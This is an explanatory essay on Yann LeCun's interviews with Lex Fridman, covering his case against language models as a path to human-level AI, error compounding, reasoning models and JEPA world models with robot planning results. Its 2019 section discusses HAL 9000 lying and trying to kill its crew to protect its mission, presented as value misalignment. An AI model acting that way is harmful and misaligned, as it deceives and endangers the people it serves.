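# Yann LeCun's 2024 interview with Lex Fridman on the limits of language models and the risk from AI

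## The interview and the two that came before it

On 7 March 2024, the computer scientist Lex Fridman released episode 416 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long interview with Yann LeCun about the future of artificial intelligence. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He is one of the founders of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and is best known for the convolutional network, a design that let computers read handwriting and recognise images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

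People paid attention in large part because of the other two laureates, Hinton and Bengio. In May 2023 both had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI had released GPT-4 almost exactly a year before the interview. LeCun thought that models like it would not lead to human-level intelligence and that the talk of extinction rested on mistakes, and he argued both points bluntly on social media. In the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman called the position somewhat controversial and noted that Meta was publishing many of its biggest models for anyone to use.

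Two recent events also ran through the conversation. Google's Gemini had just drawn ridicule for historically false pictures, among them a black George Washington, and LeCun's colleagues had published a new video model, V-JEPA, the week before. The chapter list on the episode's page, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#416*, starts with the limits of language models and is still going, on humanoid robots and hope, after two and a half hours. Four claims carry most of it:

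- Large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they barely understand the physical world, remember, reason or plan.
- Systems that learn how the world works from video, by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next, might get there.
- AI models should be open, so that anyone can download and adapt them, because otherwise a few companies will control what everyone reads and hears.
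- The scenarios in which AI escapes control and kills everyone depend on assumptions that are mostly false.

Fridman had interviewed LeCun twice before, in August 2019 and January 2022. LeCun had already made much of his 2024 argument in those interviews, and he had also made a prediction that anyone with a chatbot can now test.

### How a language model learns and writes

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To train one, engineers take a passage from an enormous collection of text, have the network predict the next token, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They repeat this trillions of times. In symbols, the network estimates p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), and training reduces the average of −log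 p for the true next token.

To write text, the same network reads a prompt and outputs its list of probabilities for the next token. A program draws one token from the list, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network on the result. LeCun insists on the full name, autoregressive LLM, because each output goes back in as input. Before release, companies usually tune the network further on answers that people have written or rated.

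In the first stage, nobody labels the text because it already contains the right answers. LeCun calls this self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict a hidden part of its input from the rest. Next-token prediction is one example. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, instead learned by filling in words missing from the middle of a passage. LeCun said in 2019 that he avoided the older term "unsupervised learning" because specialists took it to mean clustering, while the public took it to mean that machines would soon learn with nobody in charge.

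LeCun preferred this method to the alternatives because it gives the machine more information to learn from. In his 2022 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* (episode 258), he compared the amounts. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, occasionally gives the machine a single number. A labelled picture from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, gives it a little under 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). When the machine predicts what happens next in a video, it can check its guess against an entire clip. This comparison overstates video's advantage, because much of the detail in a clip is impossible to predict. LeCun knew this, and this problem became the starting point for the systems he proposed instead of LLMs.

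LeCun did not foresee that a simple version of the method would succeed first, in text. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the surprise, which came after he had worked on prediction in video for at least ten years, hoping that a system trained this way would come to understand how the world works.

### 2019: HAL 9000 and the law

Fridman opened the first interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* (episode 36), by asking whether HAL 9000 was flawed or even evil. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, tries to kill the astronauts because it expects them to interfere with the mission. LeCun said HAL was neither flawed nor evil, but an example of what people call value misalignment. He explained that someone gives a machine an objective and leaves out constraints such as not killing people, and the machine, "given the power, will do stupid things"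 to reach it.

That is close to the worry behind the 2023 statement, and LeCun readily granted it, but he denied that the problem was new. A law sets out what people can and cannot do and the penalties for breaking it, which changes what they find worth doing. In his terms, a legal code is an objective function, a quantity that a system tries to maximize or minimize, and people have been designing those for each other for millennia. He expected lawmaking and computer science to converge eventually.

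The comparison is good up to a point. Laws apply to people who mostly share the lawmaker's sense of what is obvious, and courts and police enforce them. LeCun raised this difficulty himself when he said that rules sometimes have bad side effects, so people need to be free to break them where they obviously should not apply. That requires recognizing the obvious exceptions, which HAL, by LeCun's own account, fails to do.

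LeCun said an improved HAL should not have to keep secrets and tell lies, because the conflict this creates breaks HAL in the film. He thought designers of autonomous systems could hardwire some rules, as a counterpart to the Hippocratic oath, but he considered Asimov's three laws of robotics impractical. He did not think any of this was worth much effort in 2019, because nobody had a design for an autonomous intelligent machine that could be given an objective.

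Later in the same conversation, he sketched one anyway. It has a hardwired part that computes how content the system is, a part that predicts that contentment, a part that searches for the best course of action, and a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action. He said such a system can be stupid in three ways: its world model is wrong, its objective does not match what anyone wanted (a human with this problem would be a psychopath), or it cannot work out what to do.

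LeCun doubted that language alone could give a machine a world model. Asked whether BERT understood anything, he said it had a shallow understanding of text, but that human-level intelligence would need to ground language in reality. He explained grounding with a pair of sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. A reader can tell because they know about sizes and containers. LeCun did not believe that a machine could learn everything of this sort from being told about it, and he doubted that language had the bandwidth. He thought a robot body was not strictly necessary and that video or a virtual environment might be enough.

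Language models now interpret the trophy and suitcase sentences correctly. This is only weak evidence against LeCun, because he used the sentences to explain a word and did not predict that text-trained models would fail on them, though he did make a prediction in 2022.

### 2022: the object on the table

The second interview took its theme from an article LeCun wrote with his colleague Ishan Misra, which called self-supervised learning the dark matter of intelligence. Dark matter makes up most of the matter in the universe, but nobody has seen it directly. LeCun claimed that, likewise, most of what people and animals know comes from a kind of learning that machines did not yet reproduce properly. Babies can hardly act on the world, so they mostly watch it. A teenager who has spent years watching it learns to drive in about 20 hours. A machine that learned by trial and reward alone, with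 no model of the world, would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times before it learned not to. LeCun thought that a house cat, with some 800 million neurons, had more common sense than the best AI system of the day, and that it had learned almost everything it knew by self-supervision.

LeCun said self-supervision had worked for language and not for vision because uncertainty is easier to represent in text. If a sentence says that the *blank* chases the *blank* in the savannah, the first gap might be a lion or a cheetah and the second a zebra or a gazelle, and a network can represent this uncertainty by giving a probability to every word in a dictionary of perhaps 100,000. A video clip has an infinite, continuous range of possible continuations, and nobody knew how to assign probabilities over that range. In 2019 he had explained that a network trained to minimise the squared error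 in its forecast of a man talking produces a blur, because the forecast with the lowest squared error is the average of all the places where his head might be.

LeCun concluded that vision was the medium that mattered, even though machines could not yet handle it, because text contains so little information about the world. He compared the hope of getting intelligence from text alone to Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense facts by hand, and called it "basically hopeless". He gave the example of an object on a table, which everyone knows will move if the table is pushed. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and he argued that a machine trained on text, however powerful ("your GPT 5000 or whatever it is"), would never learn it.

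GPT-4, released fourteen months later, correctly answers that the object moves with the table, and may add that a sudden shove could make the object slide or topple. Because GPT-4 can also take images as input, it is an imperfect test of what a model can learn from text alone, but models trained only on text also answer correctly. LeCun had ruled this out at any scale, so his prediction was wrong.

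In 2024 Fridman offered LeCun one possible explanation for why it was wrong, though he wasn't talking about the table. He suggested that ordinary writing implies a lot about everyday physics. If he knocked a cup over, LeCun would probably make fun of him, and the joke would rely on the fact that cups fall and break. Fridman thought a model could work out the physics from enough such jokes. LeCun was not persuaded. His general explanation for why LLMs answer well is that people ask similar questions and companies tune their models on the common ones, so the models do well on those and fail badly on others. He gave the same explanation to Manyika in 2026, adding that a system can look very smart and then lack some basic notion because nobody trained it on that version of the question.

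Models might be right about the table because LeCun's remark put the missing fact into words and transcripts of the episode are on the web. Even so, his prediction would be wrong, because a model that can pick up the fact from examples in text shows that text can convey it. Nor would the transcripts explain why the same models are right about a cup on a tray or a box on a cart, unless someone had written out each case separately. Fridman's explanation fits better. The table example does not settle whether a model that can describe the push could also guide a robot arm through it, and LeCun's larger claim, that text holds too little about the physical world, is partly about that ability.

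### 2024: what had changed

About an hour into the third interview, LeCun offered a new example, that he cannot get from New York to Paris by snapping his fingers, but this time he conceded in advance that a system could probably learn it from reading. He said there were probably more complex cases that an LLM "may never have encountered" and might not be able to judge. In 2022 he had said "never". A few minutes later he restated the general point as a claim about quantity, that most of what babies learn about the world is not in any text. This position is more careful, and a chatbot's correct answer to a single question would not refute it.

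The rest of LeCun's core position barely changed in five years. In all three interviews he wanted machines to learn by watching, as babies and cats do, and to plan by running a world model forward and choosing the actions with the best predicted result. Each time he cited the same precedent, model predictive control, which engineers have used since the 1960s to plan the paths of rockets. He also used the example of the teenage driver in all three.

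By 2024, though, LeCun had become more critical of generative models. In 2022 Fridman asked whether filling in blanks could solve intelligence for both vision and language, and LeCun called it "our best shot at the moment". He also described a new paper from Meta's own lab, in which a network was trained to restore hidden patches of an image, and said the method worked very well. In 2024 he cited the masked autoencoder, a method from that lab that fits this description, as an example of what does not work, and he told anyone interested in human-level AI to "abandon the idea of generative AI".

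The dispute over catastrophic risk from AI was also more prominent in 2024. In 2019, LeCun had found the question of what constraints to build into a machine's objective too abstract. Now part of his answer to the people he calls doomers was to put guardrails in the objective, starting with obedience to humans. HAL came up again, this time in a joke by the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who had imagined it telling an astronaut that whether to open the pod bay doors is "a complex and nuanced issue". Fridman worried aloud about AI overlords who talk like a corporate press office. LeCun's answer was open models built by many different people. He told Fridman that he considered the concentration of power in proprietary systems a much bigger danger than everything else.

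He has since left Meta and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, while remaining a professor at New York University. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he said of reaching human-level AI just by scaling up LLMs, "This is just not going to happen." He has been advising researchers not to work on LLMs. He does expect machines to eventually match people in every domain, and told Manyika that there was no question in his mind about it.

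## Whether language models can reach human-level intelligence

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, LeCun argued that LLMs lack essential parts of human-level intelligence. He said that humans and other intelligent animals understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and that LLMs can do none of these or can do them only "in a very primitive way". He still thought LLMs were useful and that people could build a whole range of products on them.

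LeCun spent the least time on memory. An LLM's weights stop changing when its training ends, so it loses whatever it picks up in a conversation once the text is gone. Companies now work around this by having the model write notes to a file and read them later. This memory is crude and sits outside the network, but it lets a model continue a job it began last week. Fridman had suggested building memory and reasoning on top of a language model in roughly this way. LeCun answered that many people were working on reasoning and planning, and that they would soon find out how hard it was.

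He backed the rest of the list with three arguments that anyone can check, about data, errors and computation.

### How much a child sees

LeCun compared what an LLM reads with what a small child sees. A large model in early 2024 trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At two bytes each, that makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the capacity of the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second:

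16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁷ bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is about 58 times as much as the text. LeCun took this as evidence for his long-held view that language has too little bandwidth to teach a machine about the world.

LeCun's figure for the optic nerve's data rate was probably ten times too high. The LessWrong post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for both. At that rate, the child has seen only about six times as much data as the model has read.

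LeCun himself now uses 2 megabytes a second for the optic nerve. In a recent interview, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he estimated the training text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, which he rounded up to 100 terabytes (10¹⁴ bytes). His total for the child's vision was also about 100 terabytes. The Decoder gives the same total for vision in its report of LeCun's debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, but still cites the old rate of 20 megabytes a second, which would give a total ten times as large. The ratio of visual data to text has therefore fallen from 58 to 1 to about 1 to 1 in under three years, mostly because LeCun corrected his figure for the optic nerve and partly because companies now train on more text.

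LeCun still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, but the new numbers support this much less than the old ones did. When the ratio was 58, he could argue that there was not enough text, but now he has to argue that text is the wrong kind of data, however much of it there is. The byte counts don't support that argument, though it may well be true, since a terabyte of video of cups surely holds more about how cups move than a terabyte of novels.

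Fridman objected to the comparison, saying that language is already compressed, so a byte of text carries more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun agreed but argued that this was a disadvantage. A network that learns by prediction has to find regularities in its data, and it finds more of them when the data is redundant, meaning that one part reveals a lot about another. Visual data is very redundant, more so than text.

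LeCun is right that compression can go too far, since a perfectly compressed file looks like random noise and a network could learn nothing from predicting it. But text is nowhere near that point. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries around one bit per letter, against 4.7 bits for letters picked at random. LeCun's answer also weakens his own calculation. If most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, then counting every byte greatly exaggerates how much a child has to learn from. The LessWrong post's author guessed that the real information content was orders of magnitude lower.

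People born blind also learn that objects fall and that solid things don't pass through each other. LeCun could reply that touch has a bandwidth similar to that of vision, as he told Fridman.

A bigger difficulty for the argument is that the leading models now train on images as well as text, and some also train on video. LeCun did not think this would help much. In 2024 he called it cheating, because it uses language as a crutch for vision systems that haven't learned to see properly, and he said it would not bring a model to a cat's understanding of the world. That claim needs a separate argument, since even if he is right about training on text, the models that companies sell may not have the same limits.

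### Errors that pile up

LeCun's second argument is about length. Suppose that every token an LLM writes has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If those errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, an answer of *n* tokens is still good with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The probability that an answer contains no errors falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a one in 22,000 chance of being free of errors. If real models behaved this way, LLMs could almost never write a long program that works.

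LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". His argument also assumes that the model never recovers from an error, which is at least as strong an assumption, and he did not mention it. If the model corrects 99% of its errors, only one token in 100,000 contains an uncorrected error, and the same answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about 90% of the time.

Fridman asked whether models might be drawn toward true answers because their training text contains so much truth. LeCun thought this would happen only near the common questions that companies tune their models on, perhaps 80% of what people ask, and he compared the result to a giant lookup table. He said people had replaced a few words of an English question with their equivalents in another language and got nonsense back. Today's models mostly handle such questions, which a lookup table could not do.

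Errors are also not always independent, since one mistake can make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested models on a simple task, keeping a running total over many steps. The models had the plan and all the facts they needed, so only the execution could go wrong. Their accuracy on each step fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers filled the record of earlier steps with mistakes, so the models were partly repeating earlier errors. Making the models larger did not fix this, but having them reason before each step did. Models can therefore do worse than LeCun's formula predicts if they never check their work, but checking can make them do far better than it predicts.

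In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at the research group METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then found the length of task that each model completes half the time. That length was about 50 minutes for the best model in early 2025, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

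The philosopher Toby Ord looked at the same data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) and found a pattern similar to the one LeCun describes. The results fit a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. On this model, an AI that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of under a minute.

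Ord's finding is the best evidence for LeCun's argument, since it suggests that success does decay exponentially with length. But LeCun was wrong to treat the rate of decay as a permanent feature of systems that write one token at a time. The rate has fallen with each generation of models, even though they all still write that way.

### Thinking before answering

LeCun offered his third argument as evidence that LLMs reason only in a primitive way. To produce a token, an LLM passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, which takes about the same amount of computation however hard the question is. (Tokens late in a long text take a little more because there is more earlier text to process, not because they are harder.) If the answer has to be yes or no, the model uses about as much computation on whether Paris is in France as on whether an unproved theorem is true, whereas people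 spend longer on harder problems.

A simple way around this, already well known in 2024, is for the model to write more tokens before it answers. To multiply two four-digit numbers without intermediate steps, it would have to compute the first digit of the answer in a single pass through its layers. If it writes out the partial products first, each pass does only a small part of the calculation and can use the results of earlier passes. LeCun's own statement of the argument allows for this, because he said that the computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer, and a harder problem can have a longer answer.

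LeCun told Fridman that he expected many systems in the next few years to plan their answers before giving them, but that their design would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. In the design he described, one network takes a question and a possible answer and outputs a single number, close to zero if the answer is good and large if it is bad. The system starts with a rough answer, represented abstractly rather than in words. It adjusts that representation step by step to lower the number, and then a simple decoder turns the result into text. He also advised using reinforcement learning as little as possible, because it needs so many trials.

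OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, six months after the interview. It spent more computation on harder problems, as LeCun had said such systems would. But it was an LLM that reasoned at length in writing before answering, and OpenAI had trained it to do so with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for a similar model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took an ordinary pretrained LLM, gave it problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers, without showing it any worked examples at this stage. During training, the model began to write out longer reasoning and recheck its own steps, and its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. It had the same architecture as before and still generated one token at a time.

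LeCun deserves some credit for saying that a system should first learn good representations by prediction and then use reinforcement learning to adjust them, since DeepSeek followed that order. But going from 16% to 71% is a large gain for an adjustment, and he clearly did not expect machines to learn to reason through reinforcement learning on an LLM.

LeCun also said that an LLM just produces one token after another without planning the answer. He contrasted this with his own thinking, which he said is much the same in French and English, apart from puns. He works out what he wants to say and then puts it into one language or the other.

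In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model. When they asked it to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model had "rabbit" active as a possible ending before it wrote any of the second line, and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". They also asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used much of the same internal machinery for all three, with language-specific parts supplying the final word.

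This is close to what LeCun said LLMs don't do. The model planned only a line of verse ahead, which doesn't show that it could plan a month's work. But a system that writes one token at a time can evidently still plan ahead to the end of a line, as people plan ahead when they speak.

### The Riemann hypothesis and LeCun's reply

In March 2024 LeCun said that LLMs "can't really reason". In 2026 they began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list some of these results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI followed in September with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October with hundreds more results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

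Bernhard Riemann made this conjecture in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Many mathematicians considered the conjecture the most important open problem in their subject. As Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several checkers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post on the news *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using a well-known insult for LLMs, and then explained to angry readers that he was joking.

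The proof is a good test of the formula for compounding errors. If each line had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and nobody could fix errors, all 17 million lines would be correct about once in 24 million attempts. Claude was writing in a language where a checker can reject a bad step, so errors did not have to accumulate.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude's work for months. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised LLMs for as long as LeCun has, argues that an AI with general intelligence would not have needed that guidance. He also says that the proof is 250,000 pages long and that nobody has yet drawn a general lesson from it. De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof that gives people no insight should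 not count as a proof. Their objection concerns what mathematicians want from a proof. It does not make the reasoning less correct, and a person or an AI still had to do that reasoning.

LeCun has adjusted his position to allow for results like these. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI replays knowledge that people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026) reports that he explained the exception at the same event by saying that predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, while most information in the real world is much harder to predict. In *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), he contrasts machines that prove theorems with robots that struggle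 with a ten-year-old's chores. At a summit in Paris in July 2026, he called LLMs "completely useless" on real signals such as video and industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

Mathematicians had failed to find the proof for 167 years, so "predictable" is an odd word for it. Two other features of mathematics, both of which LeCun has pointed to, explain the success better. Mathematical symbols are discrete, so a network can give each possible next symbol a probability. A program can also check the result, as LeCun said in his *Daedalus* piece with Manyika, so a system can rate its own work and learn from it without waiting for a person.

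The second feature can support a very different conclusion from LeCun's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades and expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively. Besides mathematics, that includes most of engineering and, Yudkowsky adds, improving AI. If Yudkowsky is right, LeCun's special case covers much of what people use their intelligence for. It would still leave out tasks that are slow or expensive to test, such as picking up an unfamiliar object in a real kitchen.

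ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing what LeCun says is missing. It is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. LeCun had told Fridman that an LLM could plan a trip from New York to Paris if it had seen similar plans, but could not plan for a situation it had never encountered. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the best models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% in the standard one. The games were not wholly unfamiliar by then, because OpenAI had had eight months to prepare for games of this kind, and the coloured squares on which they are played are again discrete symbols. Even so, a model cannot win the games by repeating a plan from its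 training data.

LeCun also argues that the systems getting these results are not really LLMs. He told Manyika that a "pure LLM" does no search. Systems that produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", and he considers even their search very primitive because it operates on strings of tokens rather than abstract representations. A 17-million-line proof does at least fit his complaint about inefficiency.

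The distinction is fair for some systems, but it doesn't cover a model like DeepSeek-R1, which, when it answers, writes a single sequence of tokens with no second network to judge it. That is an autoregressive LLM by the definition LeCun gave Fridman. The distinction is also hard to reconcile with what he has predicted elsewhere. In December 2025, on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he described the industry's path to superintelligence as training bigger LLMs, adding synthetic data, hiring thousands of people to school them and inventing new tweaks to reinforcement learning, and said it was "just never going to work". That prediction was plainly about LLMs with all these additions, so he can't discount what they achieve by saying the additions make them something else.

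## The world models LeCun proposed instead

LeCun told Fridman that a machine can probably learn how the world works through prediction, but not by predicting words. He and his colleagues at FAIR, Meta's research lab, spent about ten years trying to train networks to predict video, giving them the start of a clip and having them produce the rest. He called this essentially "a complete failure".

He explained why with the example of a camera panning across the room where they were talking. From the first frames, a network could predict that more wall is coming, and perhaps a light, but not what the painting on the wall looks like or the texture of the carpet. A language model gives every possible token a probability, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible carpet, so a network that predicts pixels spends a lot of its capacity on details it cannot predict.

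LeCun wanted these networks to learn good representations, which he judged by how well they helped with other tasks. The masked autoencoder's representations were much worse for recognising objects than those of the same network trained on labelled pictures. He concluded that the architecture was fine but that reconstruction was the wrong task to train it on.

Three weeks before the interview, OpenAI had announced Sora, which generated sharp videos up to a minute long. A model like Sora doesn't need to reproduce the real carpet, because it can make up a plausible one. LeCun's argument is therefore weak as a case against generating video, but stronger as a case against expecting a network to learn physics that way. Experiments are needed to test whether a network can.

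### Predicting a summary of the picture

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. V-JEPA, the video version, works like this:

1. Take a clip *y* and hide part of it, which leaves *x*. V-JEPA hides the same region in every frame, typically for 16 frames.
2. Run *x* through an encoder *E*, a network that outputs a representation. Run the whole clip through a near-copy of the encoder, *Ē*.
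3. Have a second network, the predictor *P*, use *E(x)* to predict the representation of the hidden part. Markers Δ tell it which patches are missing.
4. Adjust *E* and *P* to make the prediction error smaller, and repeat with another clip.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, write the error as

L = ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers, over the hidden patches only. "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training treats the target as fixed.

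The encoder learns together with the predictor, so it can reduce the prediction error by leaving out details that can't be predicted. LeCun gave the example of a windy street, where the representation can record that leaves are moving without recording where each leaf is. In a 2026 discussion with Manyika, he compared this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position of any molecule.

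Unfortunately, the encoder can also drop everything. If it outputs the same numbers for every clip, the prediction is always perfect and the representation is useless. This is called collapse. (LLMs avoid it automatically, because their probabilities must add up to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the others'.)

Contrastive training prevents collapse by also showing the network pairs of different images and pushing their representations apart. LeCun published a version in 1993, but he now thinks it needs far too many pairs, because two images can differ in so many ways. He prefers non-contrastive methods, which need no such pairs. V-JEPA trains only the encoder that sees the incomplete clip, and updates *Ē* slowly by setting its weights to a running average of that encoder's weights. Other methods add a term to the loss that forces representations to spread out, which rules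 out a constant output.

### Planning by search

To make a model that fills in gaps in a video useful for acting, LeCun would give it an action as input along with the video. For instance, a model trained on footage from a car's dashboard camera and the angle of the steering wheel could learn roughly how the view will change if the driver turns the wheel ten degrees.

A machine with such a model can plan by trying out actions in its head. It encodes what it sees now as *z* and a picture of the goal as *z_goal*, and looks for the actions *a₁…a_T* that minimise

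‖ P(a₁…a_T ; z) − z_goal ‖₁

The system carries out the first action, observes the result and makes a new plan. This is model predictive control, the method behind the rocket trajectories LeCun likes to cite. Engineers wrote the rocket's equations by hand, but this system learns its model from video.

LeCun's proposed system for answering questions would search in the same way. It would look for the answer with the lowest score, which he calls its energy. To find it, the system would use gradient descent, repeatedly making the small change to the answer's representation that lowers the energy fastest. He pointed out that companies already train a similar scorer when they build a reward model to predict how people will rate an answer. They use the reward model to tune an LLM, whereas his system would use its scorer while answering. He uses the term "objective-driven AI" for systems that work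 by minimising an objective, and he would include safety conditions in that objective.

LeCun set aside how to train a scorer that can judge hard answers, which is probably most of the problem. A thorough search will also find bad answers that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. Nobody has yet built a text system of this kind that competes with the leading LLMs.

Long plans are a further difficulty. LeCun's standard example is getting from his office in New York to Paris. The goal splits into reaching the airport and catching a plane. Reaching the airport means finding a taxi, which means taking the lift down to the street, which means standing up. The smallest steps are muscle movements lasting milliseconds. He couldn't plan the whole trip at that level even with unlimited computing power, because he doesn't know how long the taxi will take to arrive.

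The machine has to plan at several levels, with less detail at the higher ones. Engineers could already design two levels by hand, one to choose a robot dog's path and another to move its legs. But LeCun said there was "zero demonstration" of a system that had learned the levels itself. He conceded that an LLM could plan the higher levels, down to the point where the actions could no longer be described in words.

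### What JEPA models have learned

LeCun mentioned to Fridman that V-JEPA seemed able to tell possible videos from impossible ones. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, with a method psychologists use on babies. They showed the model pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. They counted the model as right if its prediction error was larger on the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

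V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, the simplest of three tests, and 66% and 62% on the others. A model that predicts pixels and two multimodal LLMs, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70% on IntPhys.

This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that a network can learn some physics from video, but weaker evidence that rival methods can't, as Garrido and colleagues acknowledge. They had to ask the two LLMs in words which clip was impossible, and those LLMs are now more than two years old. V-JEPA also did no better than untrained networks on collisions, or on whether solid objects pass through each other. When Meta released a harder test, IntPhys 2, in June 2025, most models scored close to chance, while people got nearly everything right.

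V-JEPA 2, released the same month, was the first big test of the planning idea. Meta trained its encoder on over a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a new predictor, which also took actions as input, on less than 62 hours of robot arm video. The researchers tested the model on arms in two labs that were not in the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate human operators, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

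Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, by using Cosmos to plan in the same way. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the cup or box task. This supports LeCun's view that generating the details is wasteful when planning. But Assran and colleagues built V-JEPA 2 themselves, and as far as they knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before.

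For each pick-and-place task, people in effect did the robot's high-level planning by giving it three pictures to aim for in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The researchers also had to move the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

### Learning the levels

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta, New York University and other institutions, tested a V-JEPA 2 planner without the intermediate pictures. Given only a picture of the final result, the planner failed every time, because it had to move towards the object first and that could take it further from the goal. The researchers added a second model that predicts further ahead and sets intermediate goals for the first. Success rose to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box.

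Both of those levels used the same representation, so this only partly met LeCun's challenge. In *H-JEPA* (October 2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, stacked up to four JEPAs, each with its own learned representation and each predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three. The higher levels had learned to represent where the robot was but not the position of its legs, much as LeCun doesn't think about his muscles when he thinks about getting to the airport.

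There is now a small demonstration of what LeCun said nobody could do. Adding a fourth level lowered the score in the maze to 63%, and in the simulated tasks with objects, the higher levels discarded little detail. Planning a trip to Paris is also a much larger problem than a maze. If each level doubles the time step, going from a millisecond to a twelve-hour journey takes about 25 doublings, though larger increases per level would require fewer levels.

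Zhang and colleagues found a problem with the basic idea when they used video of real robots. The encoder kept information about the room and discarded information about the robot, because the background stays the same and is easiest to predict. They fixed this by also training the model to infer the action between two successive representations. However, they only compared the model's plans with recordings of human operators and did not run them on a robot.

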